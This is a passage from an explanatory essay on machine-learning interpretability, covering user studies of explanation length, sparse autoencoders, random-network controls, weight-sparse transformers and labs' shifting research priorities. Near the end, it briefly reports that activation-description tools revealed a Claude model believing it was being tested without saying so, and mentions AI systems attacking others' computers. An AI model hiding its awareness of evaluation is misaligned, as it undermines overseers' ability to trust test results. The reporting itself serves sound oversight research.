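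The two studies also changed different things. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compared a two-feature model with an eight-feature model. Dinu and colleagues shortened the list of features on display without simplifying the underlying model. Their task was also so hard that a better presentation may not have helped much. People chose correctly 61.6% of the time with Shapley-value explanations, 50.9% and 54.2% with the two kinds of linear model, and 54.8% with random bars that contained no information. Some of them may have chosen the model with the smaller error on the example shown, despite instructions not to.

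A newer experiment did measure how well people predict a model's output and still found no significant effect of size. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, tested 340 people on neural networks that judged the quality of wine or whether mushrooms were edible. Participants studied a linear model, a decision tree or a mixture of both to help them predict a network's decisions. The linear model had three or six non-zero weights, and the tree was two or three levels deep. In every version, the explanation agreed with the network on 90% of the cases that participants saw.

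The comparison was narrower than the one between two and eight features. It was also small, with only about 57 people given each version, smaller or larger, of each kind of explanation. That is enough people to detect an effect as large as the one in the apartment experiments, but a sample that size could easily miss a difference of a third of a standard deviation.

The form of the explanation clearly affected how accurate people were. For mushrooms, people were right 78.7% of the time with a tree in front of them and 65.6% with weights. For wine, people predicting from memory were right 72.3% of the time after studying the weights and 63.9% after studying the tree. The researchers think trees suited the mushrooms because the effects of the mushroom features were less linear. An officer may therefore gain more from the right kind of model than from one with three fewer features.

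### When people prefer longer explanations

Some studies have found that people prefer larger models. Most of these studies measure people's opinions of a model and do not test whether they can use it. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) distinguishes comprehensibility from plausibility. One model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it.

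They showed crowdworkers pairs of rules, one short and one long, and asked which was more plausible. In one pair, the short rule was that a mushroom is edible if it smells of anise, while the long rule listed four properties of the gills, stalk, ring and spores. The two rules in a pair usually had similar accuracy and covered a similar number of cases. They collected 1,002 judgements of 158 pairs and calculated the correlation between length and plausibility, which is positive if people favour longer rules.

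| Subject of the rules | Correlation | Correlation after an extra check |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents | 0.05 | Not tested |
| Quality of life in cities | **0.20** | −0.03 |
| Film ratings | −0.01 | Not tested |
| Mushrooms | **0.37** | **0.28** |

The figures in bold are statistically significant. People favoured longer rules in two of the four subjects and showed no clear preference in the others.

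The extra check tested whether people preferred longer rules because they misread the word "and". If someone invites "friends and colleagues" to a party, most guests will be one or the other, but a rule with two conditions joined by "and" applies only to cases that meet both. The researchers repeated the experiment with people who had passed test questions on this point. These people no longer preferred longer rules for cities, but they still did for mushrooms, so misreading "and" can explain only part of the preference.

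A preference for longer rules may also be reasonable. The rule "an animal with a trunk is an elephant" is enough to pick out elephants, but a description that also mentions tusks, big ears and grey skin gives a better idea of what an elephant is. A loan officer who only has to apply the bank's rule may want a short one, while a new employee who wants to know what risky borrowers are like may learn more from a longer one.

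People's knowledge of the subject may matter too. As Fürnkranz and colleagues recount, Allahyari and Lavesson asked students in 2011 to compare pairs of trees and rule sets. The students found the larger models more understandable for data about labour, which they probably knew something about, but preferred the smaller models for data about contact lenses, which they probably knew less about. Allahyari and Lavesson suggest that extra steps can make a decision clearer to someone who already understands the terms. The students gave opinions and did not have to use the models, so the study does not show that they would have made fewer mistakes with the larger ones.

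People's preferences do not always match their behaviour. In the first apartment experiment, participants were more confident in the visible two-feature model than in the hidden eight-feature one, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they didn't follow it more closely. The difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment. More recently, *Unpacking Interpretability* (2026) also studied preferences, and reported a significant link between the complexity of solutions to combinatorial problems and which solutions people considered more interpretable.

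Asking people how hard a task was may be more informative than asking which model they like. In the experiments with aliens, people rated tasks harder when the rules contained more lines, output items or concepts, and the ratings largely agreed with response times. Lage and colleagues warn that this agreement may be partly because crowdworkers earn more per hour when they finish quickly, so they may dislike anything that slows them down.

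### How well crowdworkers represent experts

Most of these experiments used crowdworkers, who are cheaper and easier to recruit than doctors or loan officers. Fürnkranz and colleagues review several studies comparing crowdworkers with other participants. Crowdworkers rate their own skill with numbers about as highly as students do, and they show the usual biases in judgement. But one study found that they learn more slowly than university students and may struggle with complex tasks.

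Studies of this question often exclude many of their participants from the results. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people and analysed 367, mainly because the others had failed the practice questions. Rawshan and colleagues kept 340 people and excluded 300 who failed a simple comprehension test. When Fürnkranz and colleagues added questions about the word "and" to their entrance quiz, the failure rate for the mushroom rules rose from 13% to 44%.

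Excluding these people makes sense if the participants represent trained staff, who would learn to read the model before using it, but less sense if they represent customers. A bank can't exclude Dana for misreading a rule, and if it relied on such results, it would overestimate how many applicants understand its explanations.

Crowdworkers are probably a reasonable substitute for experts when the task is to follow a rule or add up points, because this requires little knowledge of the subject. The order of the effects may be the same for experts even if the times differ. An experienced officer would probably spend less time than a crowdworker on each extra line, but she would still need longer for ten lines than for two.

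Crowdworkers are a poor substitute for experts when the task depends on professional knowledge. Experiments that use invented aliens or features called "a" and "b" prevent participants from bringing in outside knowledge, which makes comparisons fairer. But a doctor needs that knowledge to notice that a model has the effect of asthma backwards. Experts may also want more information than crowdworkers do. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, Kononenko found in 1993 that doctors rejected the rules from a decision tree because they were too short. The doctors preferred a method that listed the evidence for and against a diagnosis from every feature. Their preference doesn't show that the longer list led to better diagnoses.

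## Which tasks favour a short explanation?

The doctors who wanted every piece of evidence had a different task from the crowdworkers who worked out apartment prices. Studies of explanation length may disagree partly because a short explanation may suit some tasks but not others.

### A summary that hides a forbidden feature

Suppose the bank's new model scores each applicant on four yes-or-no questions. It adds the points below for each yes, subtracts them for each no, and approves anyone with a total above zero.

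| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Steady income | 30 |
| Low debt | 25 |
| Male | 4 |
| Owns a home | 3 |

A short summary works well for quick predictions. A loan officer who sees only the model's two largest weights can combine them in a couple of seconds, and she will correctly predict the model's decision for 14 of the 16 possible applications.

But the law forbids the bank to use an applicant's sex, and an auditor checking for this would learn nothing from the summary. A woman with a steady income, high debt and a rented home scores 30 − 25 − 4 − 3 = −2, so the model rejects her. A man with the same answers scores 6 and gets the loan. Although sex carries only 4 points against 30 for income, it decides the outcome for two of the eight combinations of the other three answers, because the other weights nearly cancel in those cases.

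The auditor doesn't need a long explanation either. One line giving the weight on sex would answer her question and would be shorter than the officer's summary. The summary doesn't answer it because the bank chose which features to include by the size of their weights rather than their relevance to her question.

### Simulating users before recruiting people

Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, studied mismatches of this kind. Their explanations are lists of weights, one for each feature, that describe how a model treats a single case. They compared three properties:

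- A faithful explanation lets a reader reproduce the model's output for this case and for others very close to it.
- A sparse explanation, in this study, always had two non-zero weights.
- A robust explanation changes little between similar cases.

They measure robustness by the largest value of

$$\frac{\lVert E(x)-E(x')\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}$$

where $E(x)$ is the list of weights for case $x$, and $x'$ is any other case within a chosen distance. Lower values are better. The robust explanations in the study scored a perfect zero because they gave the same weights for every case. The researchers also made explanations that were both sparse and robust, so there were four types in all.

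Testing every type on every task with real people would be expensive, so they first ran the experiment on simulated users. Roboticists use the term "Sim2Real" for a similar approach, developing a system in simulation before moving to physical robots. Each simulated user is a small decision tree, at most two questions deep, that learns a task from ten solved cases. Its inputs are the features, rounded to one significant figure, and the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight in the explanation. A user with unlimited capacity gets the full sum, while one with limited capacity gets only the terms with the two largest weights.

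The researchers combined three tasks, three invented models and two kinds of user into 18 conditions. Early exploration showed that no property had an advantage in most of them. The researchers picked four conditions with clear differences and tested those on people.

They recruited 287 participants, of whom 156 passed the checks, leaving a median of ten people for each type of explanation in each condition. Participants studied ten solved cases, again about imaginary aliens, and then answered 30 questions alone. The researchers balanced the questions so that they would not simply favour their predictions. The simulated user had got ten right and ten wrong with the explanation that did best in simulation, and had done equally well on the other ten with every type.

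### Checking for a forbidden feature

In one task, a doctor diagnoses aliens and must not use a measurement called "glow". For each alien, participants had to say whether the doctor had used glow. The model standing in for the doctor switches between four sets of weights, depending on another measurement. Glow has a weight of zero in two sets, 0.2 in the third and −0.8 in the fourth.

With a faithful explanation, participants only had to check whether glow's weight was zero. The sparse explanation kept only the two largest weights. Both sets of weights that use glow contain at least two larger ones, so glow always appeared as zero. One participant noticed this during practice and doubted whether the explanation could be trusted. The robust explanation gave the same weights for every alien, so participants could not tell from it when the doctor had used glow.

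In a preliminary version of the simulation, from June 2024, simulated users of every capacity were right 94% of the time with faithful explanations and 53% to 56% of the time with the other types. The predicted advantage of faithful explanations also held in full across all human participants. This is the study's clearest result, and the cause is the same as in the loan example.

### Predicting the effect of a change

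Another task showed participants an alien's risk score and a change in one of its measurements, and asked whether the score would go up or down. For each measurement $x$, the model adds a wave to a straight line:

$$5\sin(20x)+wx$$

For a measurement with $w=20$, the wave is falling steeply at $x=0.157$, and the exact slope of the whole expression there is about −80. A reader given an explanation that is faithful near this point may therefore conclude that a higher measurement means a lower score. But if the measurement rises by 1, the line adds 20 points and the wave can subtract at most 10, so the score must go up.

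The robust explanation listed the slopes of the lines and ignored the waves, so it pointed in the right direction for large changes. Its error was about seven times that of the faithful explanation by the study's own measure of faithfulness, which covers only nearby cases. The faithful explanation would have been the better guide for a tiny change in the measurement. The bank faces the same choice when an applicant asks what would happen if she earned more, because the answer for an extra $100 may differ from the answer for an extra $10,000.

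Across all participants, robust explanations did significantly better than sparse ones, but not significantly better than any other type. Their advantage over explanations that were both robust and sparse was small in the simulation and not significant among people. Two weights may therefore be enough if they describe the overall trend.

Some participants who had robust explanations did well without using them, by working out from the practice cases which measurements raise the risk and which lower it. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that an explanation that never changes is easier to ignore, which frees people to study the examples. If so, part of the benefit came from a lack of distraction rather than from the explanation's content.

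### Predicting outputs against the clock

In the remaining task, participants used the measurements and weights to decide whether an alien was healthy. Some of them saw a countdown and a suggested time for each alien, about 13 seconds on one screen. That screen gave the following numbers:

| Measurement | Value | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core temperature | 90 | −0.13 | −11.7 |
| Glow | 40 | −1 | −40 |
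| Antenna length | 20 | 0.6 | 12 |
| Hearing | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |

One strategy participants described was to add up the products and call the alien healthy if the total was above zero. Here the total is 10.3. Somebody in a hurry who used only the two largest weights, for glow and antenna length, would get −28 and the opposite diagnosis. An explanation that listed only glow and hearing would give a total of 10 and the right diagnosis with half the work.

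In the preliminary simulation, the user with limited capacity was right 88% of the time with sparse explanations and 69% with faithful ones. The user with unlimited capacity did about equally well with both, at 88% and 92%. The limited user's better score with sparse explanations is partly due to the simulation's design, since that user can handle exactly two weights and the sparse explanation contains two.

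The evidence from people is weaker. Under time pressure, the advantage of sparse over faithful explanations was significant among the more accurate half of participants (p < 0.01) but not across all participants. Without time pressure, faithful and sparse explanations were predicted to do equally well, and better than the others. This pattern also appeared only in the more accurate half.

The test was also unusually favourable to sparse explanations, because the model uses one measurement at a time and its true weights were already sparse. The researchers made the faithful but non-sparse explanations by replacing zeros with weights of 0.6 or −0.6. Where they replaced two zeros, they chose weights that roughly cancelled. The comparison therefore suggests that unnecessary weights hinder people in a hurry, but it doesn't show whether the bank should leave out weights that affect the decision.

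### How well people matched the simulation

The simulation predicted 17 differences between types of explanation. Seven held across all participants and 13 in the more accurate half, and none was reversed. These results are encouraging for a decision tree with two levels, but the more accurate half contains only about five people per group on average.

People varied far more than the simulated users did. After practice, the researchers asked participants to describe their strategies, and classed 36 of these as reasonable and 44 as ignoring the explanation. Sixteen of those 44 were sets of rules that participants had guessed from the ten practice cases. In the glow task, four people compared glow's weight with the other weights, although they only had to check whether it was zero. A bank could train its officers to avoid such mistakes, and the differences between explanations might then be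 closer to those in the simulation.

The researchers acknowledge that they invented the models so that the properties would conflict. The study shows that the best explanation *can* depend on the task, but not how often it does with the models that banks and hospitals use.

### The cost of length in three kinds of question

Earlier experiments seem to point the other way. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, give a longer report on the rule sets for feeding and treating aliens, which took people longer to use when they contained more lines or new concepts. Each participant answered three kinds of question:

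- Simulation: what would the system recommend for this alien?
- Verification: does a suggested meal or medicine agree with the rules?
- Counterfactual: if one fact about the alien changed, would that affect whether the suggestion is right?

The researchers varied the length of the rule sets (2 to 10 lines), the number of intermediate concepts (1 to 5), and the number of times each relevant feature appeared (2 to 5). The kind of question also mattered. The table compares verification and counterfactual questions with simulation, and its ranges cover the two settings, meals and medicines. The last column shows the expected accuracy on counterfactual questions, calculated from the published statistics, for someone who gets 90% of simulation questions right.

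| Experiment | Extra time, verification | Extra time, counterfactual | Accuracy, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 4.1 to 10.5 seconds | 13.7 to 21.0 seconds | 62% to 69% |
| New concepts | 15.4 to 16.3 seconds | 8.6 to 19.9 seconds | 81% to 86% |
| Repeated features | 13.0 to 13.7 seconds | 16.6 to 20.3 seconds | 76% to 82% |

In the length experiment, asking a counterfactual question added as much time as 14 to 18 more lines of rules. People were slower and less accurate on counterfactual questions than on simulation in all six experiments, and each difference was significant in five of them.

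Yet new concepts added the most time, followed by length and then repetition, whichever question people had to answer. Lage and colleagues conclude that there may be general principles for designing explanations, and that researchers could save money by testing people on simulation alone. Their evidence that the order is the same in every task comes from graphs, not from their statistical model, which let the average time differ between tasks but assumed that an extra line adds the same amount of time in each.

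Their results don't really conflict with the Sim2Real study. A person can answer all three kinds of question by working through the rules, so the three tasks need much the same information. The rules were also the complete model, so the short rule sets left nothing out. Lage and colleagues measured the burden of reading more, while Nofshin and colleagues mostly measured what a reader loses when the explanation omits something or describes the wrong scale. The bank has to consider both. An officer who must read the whole model benefits from a shorter model, but a shorter summary of the same model helps only when the missing parts don't affect her task.

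The length of an explanation matters more when people have a time limit. In pilot studies, Lage and colleagues found that people with a deadline answered much less accurately, because they preferred guessing to leaving a question blank. They expect that greater complexity would then cause more mistakes as well as slower answers.

### Other tasks and properties

Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study of clinical decision support by Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan, in which very detailed explanations made people trust the system more but also rely on it too much. Short explanations, or none, prevented the over-reliance but lowered trust. A hospital might therefore choose a shorter explanation if it cares more about doctors catching the system's mistakes than about them adopting the system. Kulesza and colleagues found in 2013 that more complete explanations helped people form an accurate picture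 of how a recommender system works.

Newer work has done more to expand the list of properties than to settle which ones suit which task. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found 85 reported relations between properties in 34 papers. The properties include an explanation's size, the mental effort needed to use it and its relevance to the user's task. *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, argues that researchers often discuss properties such as faithfulness without stating which behaviour of the model they mean or why it matters for a given task. It argues that they should specify what an explanation covers and why that is enough. For the loan model, the officer's summary would have to state that it covers only the two largest influences on a decision, so the auditor would know not to rely on it.

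The table below matches tasks to properties on the evidence of the two sets of controlled experiments.

| Task | Helpful property | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether a model used a forbidden feature | Faithful, including small weights | Moderate: held across all participants, but with about ten people per group and one invented model |
| Predict the direction of a large change | Robust, describing the overall trend | Weak: significantly better only than sparse explanations, and some people ignored the explanation |
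| Predict an output under time pressure | Sparse, if the omitted weights don't matter | Weak: significant only among the more accurate half |
| Predict an output without time pressure | Faithful or sparse | Weak: the predicted pattern appeared only among the more accurate half |
| Work through a complete set of rules | Few new concepts, then fewer lines | Moderate for time, with 367 people over six experiments; no significant effect on accuracy |

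## Does enforcing sparsity make large neural networks interpretable?

A short list of input features does little to explain a language model, because one answer may depend on thousands of input words. Researchers have therefore applied sparsity inside the network, hoping to describe its activity at any moment with a few internal features.

When a network reads a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, one from each neuron. Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things, which makes the network harder to read. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, that the most famous such neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network has more internal features than neurons and stores them as overlapping patterns. This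 causes little confusion if only a few patterns are active at once, and a method that looks for sparse combinations might then be able to separate them.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the activity of the first:

1. They run the original network on a large amount of text and record the activations $x$ at one layer.
2. An encoder turns $x$ into a much longer list, $z$, in which most entries are zero. Each entry is the strength of one internal feature.
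3. A decoder adds up the patterns that belong to the active features, which gives a reconstruction, $\hat x$.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder so that $\hat x$ is close to $x$ although few features are active.

*Beyond Black Boxes* (2025), which applies the method to a network trained on brain recordings, gives the standard equations:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{pre}}$$

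The $W$s and $b$s are weights and constants that training determines, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The usual objective has the same form as the penalised objective for small models:

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |z_i|$$

A common variant drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries of $z$. If a layer has 4,096 activations and there are 64 times as many internal features, there are 262,144 features. With $k=32$, at most 32 of them are active for any one token.

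Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and their activations on some text are 3 and 4. The autoencoder has three patterns: (1, 0) for legal text, (0, 1) for French, and (0.6, 0.8) for French legal text. It can reproduce the activations exactly with strengths of 3 and 4 on the first two patterns, or with a strength of 5 on the third. The penalty depends on the sum of the strengths, so it is lower for the single feature "French legal text", with a sum of 5, than for the two separate features, with a sum of 7. The later layers may well treat language and subject separately, but the objective does not depend on how the network uses the activations, so the penalty would be lower for the single feature either way.

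The objective also contains nothing about people, so researchers find out what a feature means, if anything, only after training. The reconstruction error treats all deviations of the same size alike, though some affect the network much more than others. Bushnaq (2024) pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing one layer's activity with its reconstruction usually made a language model about as bad as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct was missing from the explanation, like the hidden part of HingeEBM.

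### Readable features in random networks

Large models can have hundreds of thousands of internal features, too many to label by hand, so researchers have a language model read passages in which a feature is very active and write a description of the feature. In one common test, the language model is then given passages with certain tokens marked and uses the description to predict whether those tokens activate the feature. If its predictions are accurate, the feature gets a high auto-interpretability score.

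Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked whether this score depends on the network having learned anything. They used language models from the Pythia family, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained sparse autoencoders on five versions of them:

- the trained network;
- the network with its original random weights, before any training;
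- the trained network with all its weights replaced by random ones of similar size;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings, which turn tokens into numbers, left in place;
- a control in which the trained network received new random numbers every time a token appeared.

On the largest network, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar for the trained and random versions.

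One possible reason is that a random network still preserves much of the structure of its input. The word "bank" always enters the network as the same list of numbers, and random layers may keep it distinct from other words. An autoencoder can then find a feature for "bank", and such a feature is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues' other measurements fit this account, and they show a difference between the trained and random networks that the usual score did not capture. Features in the random versions tended to respond to one or a few different tokens at every depth, while those in the trained network responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract ideas.

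The scores do separate trained from random networks in some cases. Random versions of the smallest Pythia models scored relatively low, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in a one-layer network in 2023. Using data from chess games, Karvonen and colleagues also extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues therefore don't conclude that the features of trained networks are artefacts. They recommend treating the scores as useful but insufficient, and always running the same analysis on a random network, as Adebayo and Kim did in their test of saliency maps.

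Better labels could make the features more useful, though this control would still be needed. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had an AI agent write texts that should or should not activate a feature, check the results and revise the label. The agent found that a feature labelled as expressions of knowledge about technology responded to informal French. Another feature fitted no single label, since descriptions as different as computer code and medical research did about equally well.

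A revised label ranked first for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the language model. But the agent could produce up to four revised labels for each original, and if all five were equally good, a revised one would rank first 80% of the time by chance. The individual corrections are better evidence than the overall rate.

### Comparisons with simple methods

If sparse autoencoders recover the concepts that a language model uses, they should make some practical task easier. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* with probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of a text from a network's activity. For example, a probe might predict whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a sentence mentions a living room.

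An autoencoder computes its features from the network's activity, so they cannot contain information that the activity lacks. But a probe that uses only a few meaningful features might learn from fewer examples or be less affected by misleading data. Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes that used 16 or 128 of these features with five standard methods applied directly to the activity. They used 113 data sets and the language model Gemma-2-9B.

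For most conditions, they imitated a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data. They then tested whether adding the new probes to the practitioner's options improved results on separate test data. Where validation data would have been misleading, they compared one of the new probes directly with logistic regression.

| Condition | What the researchers changed | Result with the new probes |
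|---|---|---|
| Normal | Nothing | Slightly worse |
| Little data | As few as 2 training examples | No average improvement |
| Unbalanced data | 5% to 95% of examples had the property | No average improvement |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels affected | No average improvement |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Other languages, altered names and similar changes | Often worse |

Probes with more internal features also did better, so the most readable ones were the least accurate. Still, readable features helped explain some failures. When the living-room probe did badly on translated sentences, a language model identified one of the probe's eight features as concerning equipment for scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the probe's AUROC by 0.024. Autoencoders also seemed useful for finding faults in the data sets, but the researchers could get similar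 results with simple methods.

The researchers found only a few earlier studies in which autoencoders had helped with a practical task, such as removing bias from a classifier. Each examined a single example, and some had weak comparisons. The probing study covers many more examples, but all of them involve one kind of task, and the researchers say autoencoders could still be useful for others. Probing also starts from a property somebody has already named, and an autoencoder might be more useful for finding properties nobody thought to look for.

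### The dead salmon problem

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has problems similar to those in a 2009 brain-scanning experiment. Neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis tested many places without correcting for chance.

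In its own example, the paper runs 300 sentences from film reviews through a version of the language model BERT with random weights. Several patterns in the model's activity correlated to a statistically significant degree with whether a review was positive. At the usual threshold, about 1 in 20 unrelated patterns will pass by chance, and a standard correction removes most such results. Probes are a harder case because a random network's activity still carries information about the words, so a probe trained on it can do much better than guessing. That accuracy is real, but it isn't evidence that the network has learned to recognise sentiment.

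The paper proposes testing each finding against an explicit alternative. Researchers would repeat the whole analysis on a set of random networks with the same design and check whether the trained network's result stands out. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. Researchers can also use other comparisons to answer narrower questions. For example, partly trained networks can show when a pattern appeared, and resetting one block of layers can show whether the pattern depends on what that block learned. Several of these controls take little compute, even for large models.

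But researchers cannot use random controls to determine which of several good explanations is correct. Suppose either of two parts of a network can do a job alone. Switching off one changes nothing, because the other takes over. The network then has two equally small explanations, each naming one part, and sparsity is no reason to prefer either. In exhaustive studies of toy networks, Méloux and colleagues found many incompatible explanations that were both accurate and as small as possible. The bank had the same difficulty with equally accurate models that relied on different features, but here the competing explanations are of a single network.

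To make the problem exact, the paper treats an explanation $e$ as a simpler model that must answer questions about the network, such as what would happen if a certain neuron were switched off. Its error is

$$L_\mu(e)=\mathbb E_{q\sim\mu}\big[D\big(q(\mathfrak C),\,S_e(q)\big)\big]$$

where $\mu$ describes how often each question $q$ comes up, $q(\mathfrak C)$ is the true answer for the network $\mathfrak C$, $S_e(q)$ is the explanation's answer, and $D$ measures the difference between them. Researchers choose the questions, the permitted kinds of explanation and the measure of difference. After that, which explanation is best is an objective matter, though several may tie for first place. If they do, the paper wants researchers to report all of them.

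This resembles Barbiero and colleagues' approach, in which everything can be calculated once someone has described the user. However, the error $L_\mu$ measures only whether an explanation is right about the network. The paper explicitly excludes studies of what people understand, and suggests limiting explanations to a size that people can follow. Readers' needs can therefore justify choosing the shorter explanation in a tie, even where length doesn't indicate which explanation is true.

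### Networks with mostly zero weights

A sparse autoencoder simplifies the description of a network's activity but leaves the network as complicated as before. Explanations built from its features can be very large. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) mention an earlier method that needed thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a behaviour. Their team at OpenAI instead trained language models whose connections were sparse from the start.

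After each training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 remained. They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could do the task while every other part stayed frozen at its average activation. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall accuracy. Removing only the circuit severely harmed performance, so its parts were necessary as well as sufficient.

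One task was to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A programmer could follow every step of the complete circuit, which has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. Later in the network, an attention head, which copies information between tokens, finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, so the model can output the matching mark.

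For another task, the model had to decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two. Gao and colleagues found that it detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the preceding text, and outputs two brackets if the average is high enough. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket. The complete model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting failures on new inputs is better evidence that the researchers understood the model than the size of the circuit is.

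Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability. They chose three circuits for close study because the circuits looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Even so, the bracket circuit was much less tidy than the one for quotation marks. Its main parts have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts that the explanation leaves out have another 1,217.

The models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Making the weights sparser shrinks the circuits but makes the model less capable. Enlarging a model while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed shrinks the circuits and makes the model more capable, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They conclude that nobody will be able to build the most capable models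 this way.

They also tried to explain an ordinary model with a sparse one, by training the two together with translators between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to output the other mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The results are promising but cover only two tasks in a small model.

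*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be interpreted one at a time, unlike the weights of ordinary models. The paper also counts zero weights as trivially interpretable. If 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero, nearly the whole model would count as interpretable even if none of the others could be interpreted, so only the result for the non-zero weights is informative.

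### Explanations without enforced sparsity

Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition and can often study neurons directly. In the older image network InceptionV1, almost no neurons in the last layer were interpretable. He finds that ordinary design improvements, with no change in size or training data, raise the interpretable share of that layer to between 99% and 100%. For the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function and another 7% have two related functions, when positive and negative activity are counted separately.

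In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI classed only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons as interpretable. Much of the increase since then may come from better tools and newer models, but some may come from different standards. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% figure depends on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single job. The random Pythia models also showed that a readable label doesn't prove the network uses the neuron as the label suggests.

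If he is right, networks may become sparse enough without being forced to. Goodfire also reported that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of language model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%, according to *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026). Bushnaq's warning applies here too, since a small rise in error can correspond to a large loss of computing power.

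Anthropic researchers have also used sentences instead of sparse features to explain activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), one language model describes an activation in words and another reconstructs the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly require the descriptions to be true or readable. Even so, they became more informative as training went on. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped its researchers find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and the researchers confirmed these findings by other methods.

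A sentence is easier to read than 32 numbered features, but it can also be more misleading. Readers may trust a fluent description that reconstructs the activation well but is wrong about what the activation means, so the independent checks are essential.

### How laboratories have changed their priorities

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks. It now works on specific safety problems and measures progress by performance on practical test tasks. The team recommends "method minimalism", which means trying simple methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and using complicated ones only if those fail. By this standard, a sparse autoencoder is worth using only if it does something that a simple probe cannot.

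Neel Nanda, who leads the team and also worked on the probing study, gave an example in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025). He cited Anthropic's research on whether a Claude model detected that it was being tested, in which directly adjusting the model's activations worked better than more complex methods.

Anthropic's own team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text has gone better, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools that do this.

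The change of priorities is only partly a judgment on full explanation, because Lindsey also gives reasons unrelated to the failings of earlier methods. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss what a model is doing. Anthropic also needs to investigate real incidents, including attacks by AI systems on other people's computers.

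Other companies are still interested in the more ambitious goal. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI has discussed buying or working with Goodfire, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's research.

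## How can a claim of interpretability be tested?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team now judges its methods by whether they help with practical tasks. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended this kind of test in 2017 as the most demanding of three levels of evaluation.

| Level | Who takes part | Task | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | People who will use the model | The real task, or part of it | Loan officers review applications |
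| Human-grounded | Lay people | A simplified task | Crowdworkers predict the model's decisions |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A formal proxy | A computer counts the features |

An application-grounded test gives the strongest evidence because it measures how well the system serves its purpose. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want researchers to compare the system's explanations with ones that people have written, such as an experienced officer's notes on an application. Human-grounded tests cost less and suit general questions, for example which explanations people understand best when they have little time.

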